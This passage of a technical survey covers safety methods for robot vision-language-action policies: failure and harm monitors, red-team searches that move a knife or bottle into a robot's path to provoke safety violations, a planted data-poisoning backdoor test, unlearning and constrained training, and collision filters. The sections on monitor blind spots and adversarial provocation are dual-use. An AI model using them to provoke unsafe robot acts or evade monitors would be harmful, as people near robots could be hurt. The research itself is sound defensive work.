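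SAFE uses a version whose threshold changes over time, since scores can drift upwards even when all goes well. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, give the calculation in full. One group of successful episodes supplies the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and a measure of the spread $\sigma_t$. For each episode $j$ in a second group, they find the largest deviation at any step:

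$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

The threshold is $\mu_t + q\,\sigma_t$, where $q$ is chosen so that only the permitted share of the $D_j$ exceed it. For example, if $q = 1.5$, an average of 0.20 and a spread of 0.10 early in a task give a threshold of 0.35. Later, an average of 0.30 and a spread of 0.20 give a threshold of 0.60.

Park and colleagues compared a moving threshold with a constant conformal threshold using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. On unseen tasks with π0, the moving threshold scored 0.89 and the constant threshold scored 0.70. With OpenVLA, the two scored the same.

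The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. It also assumes that new episodes resemble the old ones, which may not hold for a new task. When Gu and colleagues set thresholds on seen tasks and applied them to unseen ones, SAFE raised more false alarms than the method allows in three of five test settings.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tried to close the first gap. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, looks for thresholds that keep false alarms below a set limit and catch a chosen share of failures before they happen. It met both targets in every run where it certified a threshold. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in only 40% to 86% of those runs, though other monitors managed at most 21%. An operator who moves a robot to a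 new task should therefore collect some successful episodes of that task and set the threshold again.

### Finding the moment of failure

Copying the episode's label to every step trains a monitor on some wrong labels. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE's training still labels the grasp as failing. People could mark the moment of failure by hand, but that takes a lot of work.

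Park and colleagues found a way to estimate that moment from episode labels alone. Their first loss compares the highest score in a failed episode with the highest score in a successful one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}} = \max\big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\big).$$

The loss requires only that the highest score in the failed episode exceed the highest score in the successful one by a margin $m$. Suppose the failed episode scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and the successful one peaks at 0.3. With $m = 1$, the loss is $1 - 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5$, so training pushes the 0.8 up and the 0.3 down.

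A second loss treats the sharpest rise in score during the failed episode, here from 0.2 to 0.7, as the start of the failure. It pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. Training begins with the first loss alone, because the sharpest rise means little until the scores have some structure.

To check the estimates, the researchers had GPT-5.2 mark the start of each failure on video. For OpenVLA, the marked start came 40% of the way through an episode on average, and the estimated start came at 42%. For π0, the figures were 48% and 47%. The estimates could still be far off in single episodes, but training with the marked starts instead of the estimated ones made no clear difference for OpenVLA.

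On unseen tasks, balanced accuracy for OpenVLA rose from 0.78 with SAFE to 0.83, and for π0 it rose from 0.80 to 0.89. On a real arm running π0.5, it rose from 0.80 to 0.91 on one set of tasks and from 0.88 to 0.97 on another. In simulation, alarms came slightly before the marked failure on average, while alarms from the version of SAFE without memory came late in three of four settings. But these results average over thresholds that allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful episodes, which is too many for a household robot.

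Hand-marked failure times let designers leave out the steps after a failure when they train a monitor. Podolinsky and colleagues did this because they suspected that a monitor mainly learns from those steps what a failed scene looks like, such as a cup lying on the floor. Training on the steps before the failure improved early detection on unseen tasks by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative. Their data also label the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or no progress, so VLA-TuG can predict what is about to go wrong.

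Some monitors can be trained without failed episodes. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses linear probes to estimate task progress from π0.5's hidden states and flags episodes where progress departs from that expected from successful demonstrations. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) checks for unusual features in the last layer and for disagreement between successive action chunks. Both take fewer resources to train than SAFE, but like SAFE, they detect problems with the task, whether or not anyone could get hurt.

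### Which layers carry the signal, and what is it?

Failure seems to be detectable from hidden states across much of the network. Park and colleagues trained their monitor separately on each of OpenVLA's 32 layers. Layers 20 to 31 were generally a little better than the early ones, but the good layers differed by only about three percentage points, and an average over all layers did as well as the best single layer. Engineers therefore probably don't need to search for the best layer.

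Mahato and Ren tested only layers 8, 10 and 16 and used a narrower label, which marks whether a step falls within the 15 steps before a logged failure. They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. Within the failed episodes, their linear probe had AUROCs of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.97 at the three layers. A method that compared OpenVLA's actions under small changes to the image did no better than guessing.

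They then shifted the camera image instead of covering it, and applied the layer-16 probe without retraining. Its AUROC fell to 0.69. A third disturbance, a change of colours, caused no failures, so it could not test the probe.

Mahato and Ren rightly read this result narrowly. The score of 0.69 is evidence that the probe responds to more than black rectangles. But it may still respond to bad images in general, or to how far the task has progressed, since the steps just before a failure tend to come late in an episode. The score of 0.97 is also inflated, because the training and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting layouts and random seed. It shows that the states before a failure can be told apart from others afterwards, which is easier than predicting a failure in a new episode.

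A test could separate these explanations by including episodes in which the images are badly disturbed but the robot still succeeds. A probe that detects approaching failure should not raise an alarm in those episodes. Another test could check whether a small network that receives only the camera image does just as well. If it does, there is little reason to read the policy's hidden states. One comparison with an outside observer does favour hidden states. Park and colleagues gave the video to an 8-billion-parameter VLM and asked it at each step whether the robot was failing. The VLM had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 and took 2.3 seconds per step, while their hidden-state monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 and took a thousandth of a second.

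### Alarms that come with a reason

An operator can't tell from a single score what went wrong. MIND, the method in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, builds its score from sparse autoencoder features whose names have been tested. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues first fixed a list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closes next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active, and counted the name as valid only if this held at least 90% of the time in new episodes.

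For each named feature, MIND records whether it is active now, how often it was active over three recent periods, and how often it switched on and off. These numbers form a vector $z_t$, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The difference from a typical successful step therefore splits exactly into one part per number:

$$s_t - \bar s = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar z_j).$$

If the largest contributions to the alarm come from an active "gripper closes next" feature and an inactive "gripper near the bowl" feature, the robot is probably about to close its gripper too early. A language model turns the largest contributions into a short note.

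The label is again task failure, counted from the estimated start of the failure. In simulation with π0.5, MIND's named features detected failure about as well as a monitor that used the full hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.991 compared with 0.988. MIND raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 6% for the other monitor, and its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25. On a real robot, neither monitor was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator ended failing attempts after about two seconds.

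The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. The explanatory note gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple mechanical rule. Its concepts cover motion, contact and the stages of a task, so it can indicate that the gripper closed too early but not that the object it closed on was dangerous, such as a knife.

### From failure to harm

A monitor for harm needs recordings of robots doing harm, which ordinary datasets don't contain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, produced them in simulation. They leave the instruction alone and add one object, such as a knife or a wine bottle, to a scene that the robot normally handles well. The object starts near the gripper's usual path. If nothing bad happens, the method finds the point $x^{*}$ where the gripper came closest to the object, or closed nearest to it, and moves the object towards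 that point:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha_k\,\frac{x^{*} - p_k}{\lVert x^{*} - p_k\rVert}.$$

The step $\alpha_k$ is one centimetre or less. The search stops when the robot breaks a chosen safety rule, or after ten rounds. A rule may concern a single moment, such as grasping the knife, repeated collisions, or a dangerous sequence, such as turning on the stove and then putting a book on it. People check that a careful robot could still do the task safely.

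RedVLA provoked safety violations in 65% of runs with OpenVLA, 93% with π0 and 95% with π0.5. It also gives the clearest evidence that failure monitors are not enough. In 58% of all its runs, π0 completed the task but also broke a safety rule, and even a perfect failure monitor would not have flagged those runs.

Zhang and colleagues used such recordings to train SimpleVLA-Guard, labeling an episode as harmful if it broke a safety rule. The data are 400 safe and 400 unsafe episodes of π0 on ten long LIBERO tasks. Half of the safe episodes contain an added object that the robot avoided harming or misusing, so the guard cannot simply learn that a knife on the table means danger.

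The guard's design is close to SAFE's. At each step, the guard feeds an LSTM the 1,024 numbers that π0 computes for the first action of the chunk at the first denoising step. In unsafe episodes, the weight of the training loss grows from zero at the first step to one at the last, which discourages the guard from judging an episode by its opening image. Two of the ten tasks were held back for testing.

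| Measure | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Unsafe episodes caught, with at most 10% false positives | 73.4% | 69.1% |
| Runs with a violation, without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Runs with a violation, when the guard can halt the robot | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Success lost on harmless scenes | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

These are good results for a first harm monitor, but dangerous episodes are much rarer in real homes than in the test set. If 10 of 1,000 episodes were unsafe, the guard at the second row's settings would catch about seven of them on unseen tasks and wrongly flag up to 99 of the 990 safe ones.

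Its threshold also has the problem of repeated checks. Zhang and colleagues divide each episode into 100 time slots and allow 5% of safe episodes to exceed the threshold in *each* slot, so the share that exceeds it in at least one slot can be much higher. The small loss of success on seen tasks suggests that scores in neighbouring slots mostly rise and fall together. Still, this threshold does not guarantee that at most 5% of safe episodes will exceed it at any point, whereas SAFE's method would if its assumptions held.

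In a two-dimensional plot of π0's hidden states, unsafe episodes from different tasks fell into one region, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they share "a common latent signature". The hidden states clearly differ between safe and unsafe episodes, and some of this difference carries over to two new tasks. It is less certain that the difference represents danger, because every safe episode in the data was also a success, while many unsafe ones were probably failures. In RedVLA's main tests, 38% of π0's unsafe runs did not complete the task. If the training data had the same mix, a detector that recognized only task failure would catch 38% of the unsafe episodes with no false alarms.

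At that mix, detecting failure alone would not explain the guard's catch rate of about 70%. But failures may be more common on the long tasks it trained on, and it could also rely on the position of the added object, which the search had often moved into the gripper's path in the unsafe episodes. A fairer test would add harmless failures, such as a dropped sponge, which the guard should ignore. It would also report separately how many harmful episodes the guard catches when the robot completes its task, such as placing a book on a lit burner.

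The hidden states may not always contain information about the danger. Zhang and colleagues mapped which parts of the image π0 attended to. The map highlighted a knife through nearly all of an episode in which the robot misused it, but in another episode it hardly covered the wine bottle that the robot damaged. Attention maps are weak evidence of what a model represents, but a monitor that reads only hidden states could well miss the bottle.

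Some of this information is useful without harm labels. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses attention inside the policy to identify the object the robot is reaching for, treats the other objects as obstacles, and calculates possible collisions from their positions. This method can detect a possible collision with the pan on the way to the stove knob, but it misses the danger of the book on the burner because it treats the book as the object the robot is supposed to hold.

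## How can a safety signal be turned into a safe action?

Even a perfectly accurate danger signal doesn't determine what the robot should do next. RedVLA's guard halts the robot when its danger score is too high, but a halted robot still has to send some command to its arm and gripper at every step, and the safe command depends on what the robot is doing. A robot carrying a wine bottle should keep its gripper closed, but one holding a towel over a lit burner should not stay still.

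Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* that robots trained to avoid a task often fail to stop it once it has begun. They prohibited one simulated LIBERO task at a time and used several methods to train OpenVLA-OFT not to do it. They then tested what each policy did when started in the middle of that task.

### Taking over halfway

Refusal tests usually start with the arm in its normal starting position. A policy that has learned to stay there never reaches the middle of the task, so these tests can't show how it would behave with a bottle already in its gripper. Liu and colleagues therefore let the original policy begin the task, then handed control to the retrained one. The early handover came ten control steps after the first command to close the gripper, and the later one halfway between that point and completion. The idea comes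 from language models, which can continue a harmful answer when given its opening words, even if they would normally refuse the request.

One of the methods trained the arm to return home, much like the refusal trajectories in HazardArena. In the stove task, the resulting policy never turned on the stove from a normal start, but it did so in 97.5% of runs after an early handover and in every run after a later one. The likely reason is that its training examples interrupted the task before the hand touched the knob, so none showed the arm withdrawing after contact.

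The same method had a different problem when the task was to put a wine bottle on a rack. The robot never finished the task, but 65% of the later handovers led to a physical incident, such as a dropped bottle. Attack success rate would count all of these runs as safe.

### Learning to hold

Liu and colleagues' own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), teaches the robot to hold still at every stage of the prohibited task. It starts from ordinary demonstrations of that task. Each training sample pairs an input $x$ (camera images, joint positions and the instruction) with a chunk $A$ of eight actions. SAFI keeps the input and replaces the chunk with a new target:

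$$\bar A_{k,j} = \begin{cases} m_j & \text{for the arm, } j = 1,\dots,6\\ A_{1,7} & \text{for the gripper, } j = 7 \end{cases}$$

Here $k$ counts the actions in the chunk, $j$ counts the numbers in each action, and $m$ is the command for no arm movement. That command usually isn't zero, because the policy outputs rescaled numbers. If one coordinate usually ranges from −0.2 to 0.6, the rescaling turns −0.2 into −1 and 0.6 into 1, so 0, which means no movement, becomes −0.5.

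For the gripper, SAFI repeats the first command in the demonstrated chunk. If the demonstration keeps the gripper closed for three steps and then releases the bottle, the new target keeps it closed for all eight steps of the chunk. In a chunk from before the grasp, the gripper stays open.

Training on these targets alone would teach the robot to hold still all the time. SAFI therefore also trains on the original actions for the permitted tasks:

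$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,A)\sim D_p}\,\ell\big(\hat A_\theta(x), \bar A\big) + \mathbb{E}_{(x,A)\sim D_r}\,\ell\big(\hat A_\theta(x), A\big).$$

$D_p$ contains the prohibited demonstrations, $D_r$ contains demonstrations for the other nine tasks in the same LIBERO suite, and $\ell$ is the average absolute difference between the predicted and target numbers. The loss leaves the hidden states free to change in whatever way produces the right actions. Training took about 12 minutes per task, and the finished policy runs as fast as the original.

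The table gives the main results after a handover. The LIBERO figures cover 11 prohibited tasks from three suites. In the last column, the policy contains a backdoor that an attacker planted in its training data.

| Policy | Finished the prohibited task | Physical incident | Commands at the controller's limit | Reached the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% | 0% | 87.5% |
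| Gradient ascent | 12.2% | 16.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Return home | 11.6% | 4.1% | 0% | 0% |
| RMU | 50.6% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| SAFI | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gradient ascent trains the policy to increase its error on demonstrations of the prohibited task. This mostly prevents the robot from doing that task, but it also produces extreme arm commands and leaves the robot unable to do any permitted task. With SAFI, success on permitted tasks was 93% to 97%, compared with 94% to 99% for the original policies.

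The incident rates probably count some ordinary releases as drops, because in one suite every incident with the original policy happened in a run that successfully put the object in a basket. SAFI's rate of zero is still good evidence that its robots kept hold of objects, and direct measurements support this. In the two suites where Liu and colleagues tracked the held object, it ended up an average of 3.1 cm from where it was at the handover, and the gripper was still touching it in 97.3% of runs.

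Both halves of the loss are necessary. The policy finished the prohibited task in at least 99.7% of runs when it was trained without the holding targets. Training without the permitted tasks made it hold still, but its success on all other tasks fell to zero.

Refusals learned at the start of a task don't carry over to the middle because the training examples don't cover those later moments. Liu and colleagues gave one version holding targets only for the part of each demonstration before the gripper closes. It avoided the task from a normal start, but after a handover it finished the task in 100% of runs in one suite and 98.7% in the other. When they spread the same number of examples over the whole demonstration, both rates fell to 0.6%.

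Almost all of SAFI's remaining failures came from one task, moving a bowl from between a plate and a small dish onto the plate. After a later handover, SAFI finished this task in 27.5% of runs within 220 steps and in 37.5% within 440. By then the gripper was touching the bowl in only 32.5% of runs, whereas a scripted command to hold still kept contact in every run. Engineers may therefore do better to use the script when an outside monitor raises the alarm. SAFI is more useful when there is no separate alarm and the policy itself must detect the prohibited task.

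The test also favours holding, because Liu and colleagues included only tasks where the scripted hold prevented completion and no incident occurred. They note that an unstable object may need a controlled movement, such as putting it down, rather than a hold. All the results come from one model in simulation.

SAFI learns a list of prohibited tasks rather than a general concept of harm. The tasks in these tests are ordinary ones that the researchers declared off limits. Making the response depend on the purpose of a request would require matched pairs of requests, with the cat request in $D_p$ and the dinner request in $D_r$.

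### Why pushing hidden states away worked in one test

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method in the table that supervises hidden states directly, comes from work on removing dangerous knowledge from language models. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced an early version that pushed hidden states on dangerous topics towards those of a novice. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Linear probes could barely recover the lost knowledge.

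The later version uses a random direction. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as follows, here with the robot data sets in place of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_p}\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The first term moves the hidden state for a prohibited input towards $cu$, where $u$ is a fixed random unit vector and $c$ is a number that scales it. The second term keeps the hidden state for a permitted input close to $h_0$, its value in the original model. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

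On the backdoor test, RMU did as well as SAFI. In this test, called BadLIBERO, a particular box in the scene triggers the attack, and the robot moves the box to a place the attacker chose. After RMU training, the robot never did so and had no physical incidents. Yet on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, RMU left the prohibited task completed in 50.6% of runs. The breakdown by suite explains part of the gap:

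| RMU: finished the prohibited task | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a normal start | 0.8% | 70.0% | 48.8% |
| After a handover | 17.1% | 73.7% | 61.0% |

Liu and colleagues planted the backdoor in the model for the Goal suite, so the fairest comparison with the zero is 17.1%, not 50.6%. In the other two suites, RMU already failed often from a normal start, and the handover made this weakness worse.

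A likely cause is the similarity between prohibited and permitted inputs. In the Spatial suite, every task is to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate, and only the bowl's starting position differs. RMU has to move the hidden states for one task far away while keeping those for nine nearly identical tasks in place. The trigger box, by contrast, is a visible object that marks the poisoned demonstrations. *The WMDP Benchmark* similarly reports that RMU worked better on text when the retained data had clearly different content. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes such methods for changing all features alike when harmful and harmless knowledge overlap.

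RMU may also have needed more training or different settings. It prevented 0%, 0.3% and 27% of completions in the Spatial suite after 100, 200 and 300 updates, so it was still improving when training ended. Dang and colleagues found that the first term of the loss fails to converge if the hidden state is longer than $c$, which makes RMU less effective in a language model's middle and later layers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the target layer, the layers to train and $c$ as separate settings to tune. The 50.6% therefore applies only to one implementation, and a better-tuned one might do well on LIBERO too.

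RMU's loss doesn't specify a safe movement, a more basic problem that tuning wouldn't solve. Dang and colleagues argue that a random hidden state makes a language model less confident about its next word, so it produces wrong or nonsensical text. Nonsense is a fairly safe answer to a question about weapons, but OpenVLA-OFT's action head converts any vector it receives into a movement, and a wrong movement can knock over a glass. RMU's robots had an incident without finishing the task in 8.8% of runs in the Spatial suite and 5.7% in the Object suite. They had no such incidents in the backdoor test, but the published rates don't show whether the arm held the box, stalled or went back to the user's task. SAFE-Dict, which weakens a dangerous concept in h, doesn't specify the resulting movement either.

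### Making danger costly during training

SAFI requires someone to know the right response in advance. Reinforcement learning can find a response by trial and error if it has a measure of what to avoid. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, set the reference point for this approach. They train the policy $\pi_\theta$ to earn as much task reward as possible while keeping each kind of safety cost below a limit:

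$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\theta)\le b_i .$$

$J_r$ is the expected total reward, and $J_{c_i}$ is the expected total cost of type $i$. Training multiplies each cost by a weight $\lambda_i$ and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while it is below. The designer therefore decides how much danger to tolerate by setting the limits, and doesn't have to choose a fixed penalty for a collision.

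Zhang and colleagues trained robots to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. The simulator assigns costs using hand-written rules. The robot incurs a cost if it damages fragile objects near its target, touches dangerous equipment or bumps into something that it saw earlier but can no longer see. Total cost across three kinds of task was 84% lower than with FLaRe, a method that trains only for task success. Success rates were slightly higher, for example 63.7% compared with 60.5% on the hardest kind.

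The training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained in simple one-room scenes without special hazards, the average cost on search tasks rose from 1.9 to 5.0. On tasks that were practically impossible, SafeVLA's robots had an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe's, which kept colliding with things while making no progress. SafeVLA's robots had therefore learned to move cautiously even when they had no chance of finishing the task.

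SafeVLA uses no labels on hidden states, because the simulator supplies the cost. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator during policy training with a world model, a network that predicts the next video frames from the current ones and the robot's planned actions. The policy trains entirely within these predictions, so its mistakes cause no physical damage.

A small safety head provides the cost. It takes the world model's latent representation $z$ of the current situation and the policy's next eight actions, and predicts the chance of contact with an obstacle at each step. It was trained on 1,500 simulated episodes per task group, half of them with collisions. On held-out data, its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.97. A second classifier scores progress on the task from the predicted frames.

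For each situation, the policy proposes 16 trajectories. SafeDojo scores each one's progress and takes the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities as the cost, so that a short dangerous moment doesn't disappear in a long safe episode. It then compares the trajectories with each other:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \eta\,\frac{c_i - \mu_c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $r_i$ and $c_i$ are the progress and cost of trajectory $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the group. Training makes trajectories with a high $\hat A_i$ more likely. Suppose $\eta = 0.2$. A fast trajectory that is 1.0 standard deviations above average in progress but 1.5 above in cost scores 0.7. A slower one at 0.8 for progress and −1.0 for cost scores 1.0 and wins. As in SafeVLA, the weight $\eta$ rises when the average cost exceeds a limit.

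Robots trained this way completed 53.3% of simulated tasks without touching an obstacle, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA's method on the same base policy. When obstacles were in new places, the two methods were nearly equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%. In 50 trials per method on real arms, the rates were 70% and 36%.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the safety head. On one simulated task, removing the head lowered the rate of safe completion from 48% to 38%, but starting with $\eta = 0.2$ instead of 0.3 raised it by the same amount, from 48% to 58%. The average predicted cost at the chosen checkpoint was also only about half the limit, so the limit was no longer constraining the policy. The developers acknowledge that a low predicted cost doesn't establish that the real robot meets the original safety constraint.

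The robot uses neither the world model nor the safety head after training, so it gets no warning if it meets a danger that the head never learned. The labels record only contact with an obstacle, so a gentle touch and a violent collision get the same label, and turning on a stove to burn a cat is not labeled unsafe.

### Connecting a middle layer to the movement

In the methods described so far, the policy must learn which parts of its hidden state to use for safety. In *Act on What You See*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a useful signal inside a VLA and gave the action head direct access to it. They worked with OmniVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that steers mobile robots, and asked whether it treats people differently from objects.

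Researchers used an image generator to replace each pedestrian in a set of photographs with an object, such as a traffic cone or a potted plant, in the same place. OmniVLA planned almost the same path in both cases. How far it swerved depended mainly on how strongly the obstacle stood out from the background. Yet linear probes could distinguish the two versions from its hidden states, most easily around layer 9. Other probes predicted an approaching collision with about 74% accuracy at every depth, though the robot did nothing to prevent it.

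Wang and colleagues' method, SALSA, adds a connection from layer 9 to the action head, which originally received only the last layer. Access alone doesn't make the policy use the signal, so they also trained it on about 27,000 pairs of person and object images. The main loss for this is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.15 - (c_{\text{person}} - c_{\text{object}})\big),$$

where each $c$ is the smallest distance in metres between the planned path and any obstacle. The loss is zero once the path leaves 15 cm more room in the scene with the person. Another term asks for the same path when only the pedestrian's clothes, pose, age or gender changes.

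A second stage of training sets new targets based on what happened next in the recordings. If the robot came within 30 cm of an obstacle in the following second, the target is a slower path that steers away from it, or a stop if the distance fell below 15 cm. To keep the model from losing what it learned in the first stage, training also penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the earlier behaviour.

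In the table, counterfactual accuracy is how often the planned path gives the person more room than the matching object. A near-collision is a path that passes within 60 cm of an obstacle. Near-collisions are counted over 4,902 recorded images.

| Training | Counterfactual accuracy | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original OmniVLA) | 52.8% | 2,460 |
| Person and object pairs only | 96.0% | 2,580 |
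| Collision targets only | 36.0% | 1,043 |
| Both, no layer-9 connection or penalty | 41% | 326 |
| Both, with the connection, no penalty | 74% | 1,593 |
| Both, with the connection and penalties | 93.0% | 334 |

The connection seems to matter for treating people differently but not for avoiding collisions, which fits the probe results. Wang and colleagues suggest that the connection gives the social signal a separate path, which reduces interference from the second stage. They don't compare layer 9 with other layers, so an extra path from another layer might have worked as well.

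The 93% accuracy also overstates the change in behaviour. On average, the trained policy gave people only 4.5 cm more room than objects, while the training target was 15 cm. The loss depends only on the difference between the two distances, so the policy can reduce it by moving closer to objects instead of further from people. This may have happened in the first stage, when the average distance to obstacles fell from 79 to 68 cm.

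The probes and the trained policy could also be responding partly to traces of image editing, because the people in the main pairs are real and the objects are computer-generated. The pictures with altered pedestrians reduce this risk, since they contain edited people, but a test with photographs of real cones and plants would settle the question.

Most of these measurements come from paths planned on recordings, where the robot's choices can't change what happens next. The tests on a real four-legged robot are small but encouraging. In five trials with a pedestrian, the trained policy reached its goal every time without a collision, while the original policy reached it once and collided once.

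A version of SALSA for harmful intent would need a different training target. SALSA's loss can train the robot to leave 15 cm of extra room, but no similarly small correction would make turning the knob safe, so the robot would have to learn a separate response to the cat request, such as SAFI's hold.

### A filter outside the policy

The last option leaves the policy alone and corrects its movements just before the robot makes them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, do this with AEGIS, a filter based on a control barrier function. Such a function gives each state of the robot a number $B$ that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of danger. In AEGIS, $B$ is roughly the gap between the robot's hand and an obstacle. At every step, the filter looks for the command closest to the policy's own that doesn't close the gap too quickly:

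$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot B \ge -10\,B .$$

$\dot B$ is the rate at which the gap changes. If the hand is 2 cm from a bottle, it may approach at no more than 20 cm per second. At half a centimetre, the limit is 5 cm per second. The hand can slow down or slide past, and as long as the condition holds, the gap can never reach zero:

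$$B(t) \ge B(0)\,e^{-10t} > 0 .$$

If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the filter changes nothing. Solving the problem takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

The AEGIS safety filter has a mathematical guarantee, which no probe or trained policy in this field has, but the guarantee depends on an accurate description of the scene. A vision-language model first names the most important obstacle. An object detector then finds it in the image, and depth cameras measure points on its surface. The filter encloses these points in an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and the robot's hand in another. Hu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the hand.

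These assumptions sometimes fail in practice. To remove stray measurements, AEGIS discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre, which could cut off the handle of a pan. The ellipsoid around the robot's hand has a fixed size, so a long object in the gripper may stick out of it, and the rest of the arm is unprotected. In Hu and colleagues' simulated tests with π0.5, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. They attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, and some to the unprotected parts of the arm.

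Task success with π0.5 also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because collisions had often knocked over things the robot needed. *SafeDojo* trained OpenVLA-OFT on collision-free demonstrations, then tried AEGIS on it and got a different result. The first column below averages the *SafeDojo* results over 16 tasks.

| Policy | Episodes without a collision | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
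|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| With the AEGIS filter | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% |
| After SafeVLA training | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| After SafeDojo training | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% |

AEGIS prevented the most collisions but also made the robot fail more often. Hu and colleagues say this is probably because the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the policy then can't resume the task. This problem seems to affect OpenVLA-OFT more than π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT also had less to gain from the filter, since it already avoided collisions in most episodes.

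In the table, SafeDojo's robots avoided collisions about as often as SafeVLA's. They completed more tasks safely mostly because they completed more tasks overall.

Better perception would make AEGIS's guarantee more reliable, but the guarantee would still cover only distance. Neither Maria's dinner nor the plan to burn the cat requires a collision, so the filter passes both unchanged. The filter uses the instruction only to identify which object is in the way. A permanent barrier around the knob would block both the cat request and the dinner.

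A classifier for harmful intent could switch on such a barrier when it detects a dangerous request. The filter would keep the hand away from the knob while leaving the arm free to put down whatever it was carrying. But it would restrict the hand just as strictly if the classifier flagged a harmless request.

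## How is safety tested across tasks and scenes?

A robot may cause little harm only because it fails at its tasks, as OpenVLA-OFT did when its instructions included a reason. Researchers therefore pair each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs nearly the same movement. A robot that completes the harmless task but not the dangerous one probably isn't failing for lack of skill.

The two versions can differ in an object, the scene or the instruction. A robot might pour water into a container or onto a laptop, close a microwave with or without a cat in the door's path, or set a lit candle on a coffee table or on a windowsill beside curtains. A monitor can score well by reacting to the difference itself, for example by detecting cats when they appear only in the dangerous scenes.

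### Harm rises with skill

HazardArena pairs a safe and an unsafe version of each task. The two versions share a layout, starting positions and a type of movement, and mostly differ in an object or its destination. The tasks cover seven kinds of hazard, including fire, electricity, chemicals and the loss of valuables. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, VLA-Adapter and NORA) on demonstrations of safe tasks only, then ran each model on both versions, with about 150 episodes per version.

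On six of the pairs, π0's average completion rate for the safe tasks rose from 3% at an early checkpoint to 31% at the final one, while its rate for the unsafe tasks rose from under 1% to 26%. The model was trained on no demonstrations of dangerous acts, but it had learned movements, such as inserting an object into a slot, that also allowed it to push a fork into a power strip.

The table shows the final results averaged over ten pairs. The last column counts unsafe episodes that reached the point just before the irreversible step, such as the moment the fork arrives at the slot.

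| VLA | Safe version completed | Unsafe version completed | Unsafe divided by safe | Unsafe version nearly completed or completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.0% | 6.3% | 0.90 | 13.0% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25.3% | 21.9% | 0.87 | 44.2% |
| NORA | 27.7% | 22.7% | 0.82 | 49.7% |
| π0 | 36.1% | 32.9% | 0.91 | 61.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT caused harm about a fifth as often as π0, so by harm alone it would look like the safest of the four. But it also completed the safe tasks about a fifth as often. The ratio

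$$R = \frac{\text{completion rate on unsafe versions}}{\text{completion rate on safe versions}}$$

corrects for this, and it is nearly the same for both models. OpenVLA-OFT is less skilled, with no sign that it is more careful.

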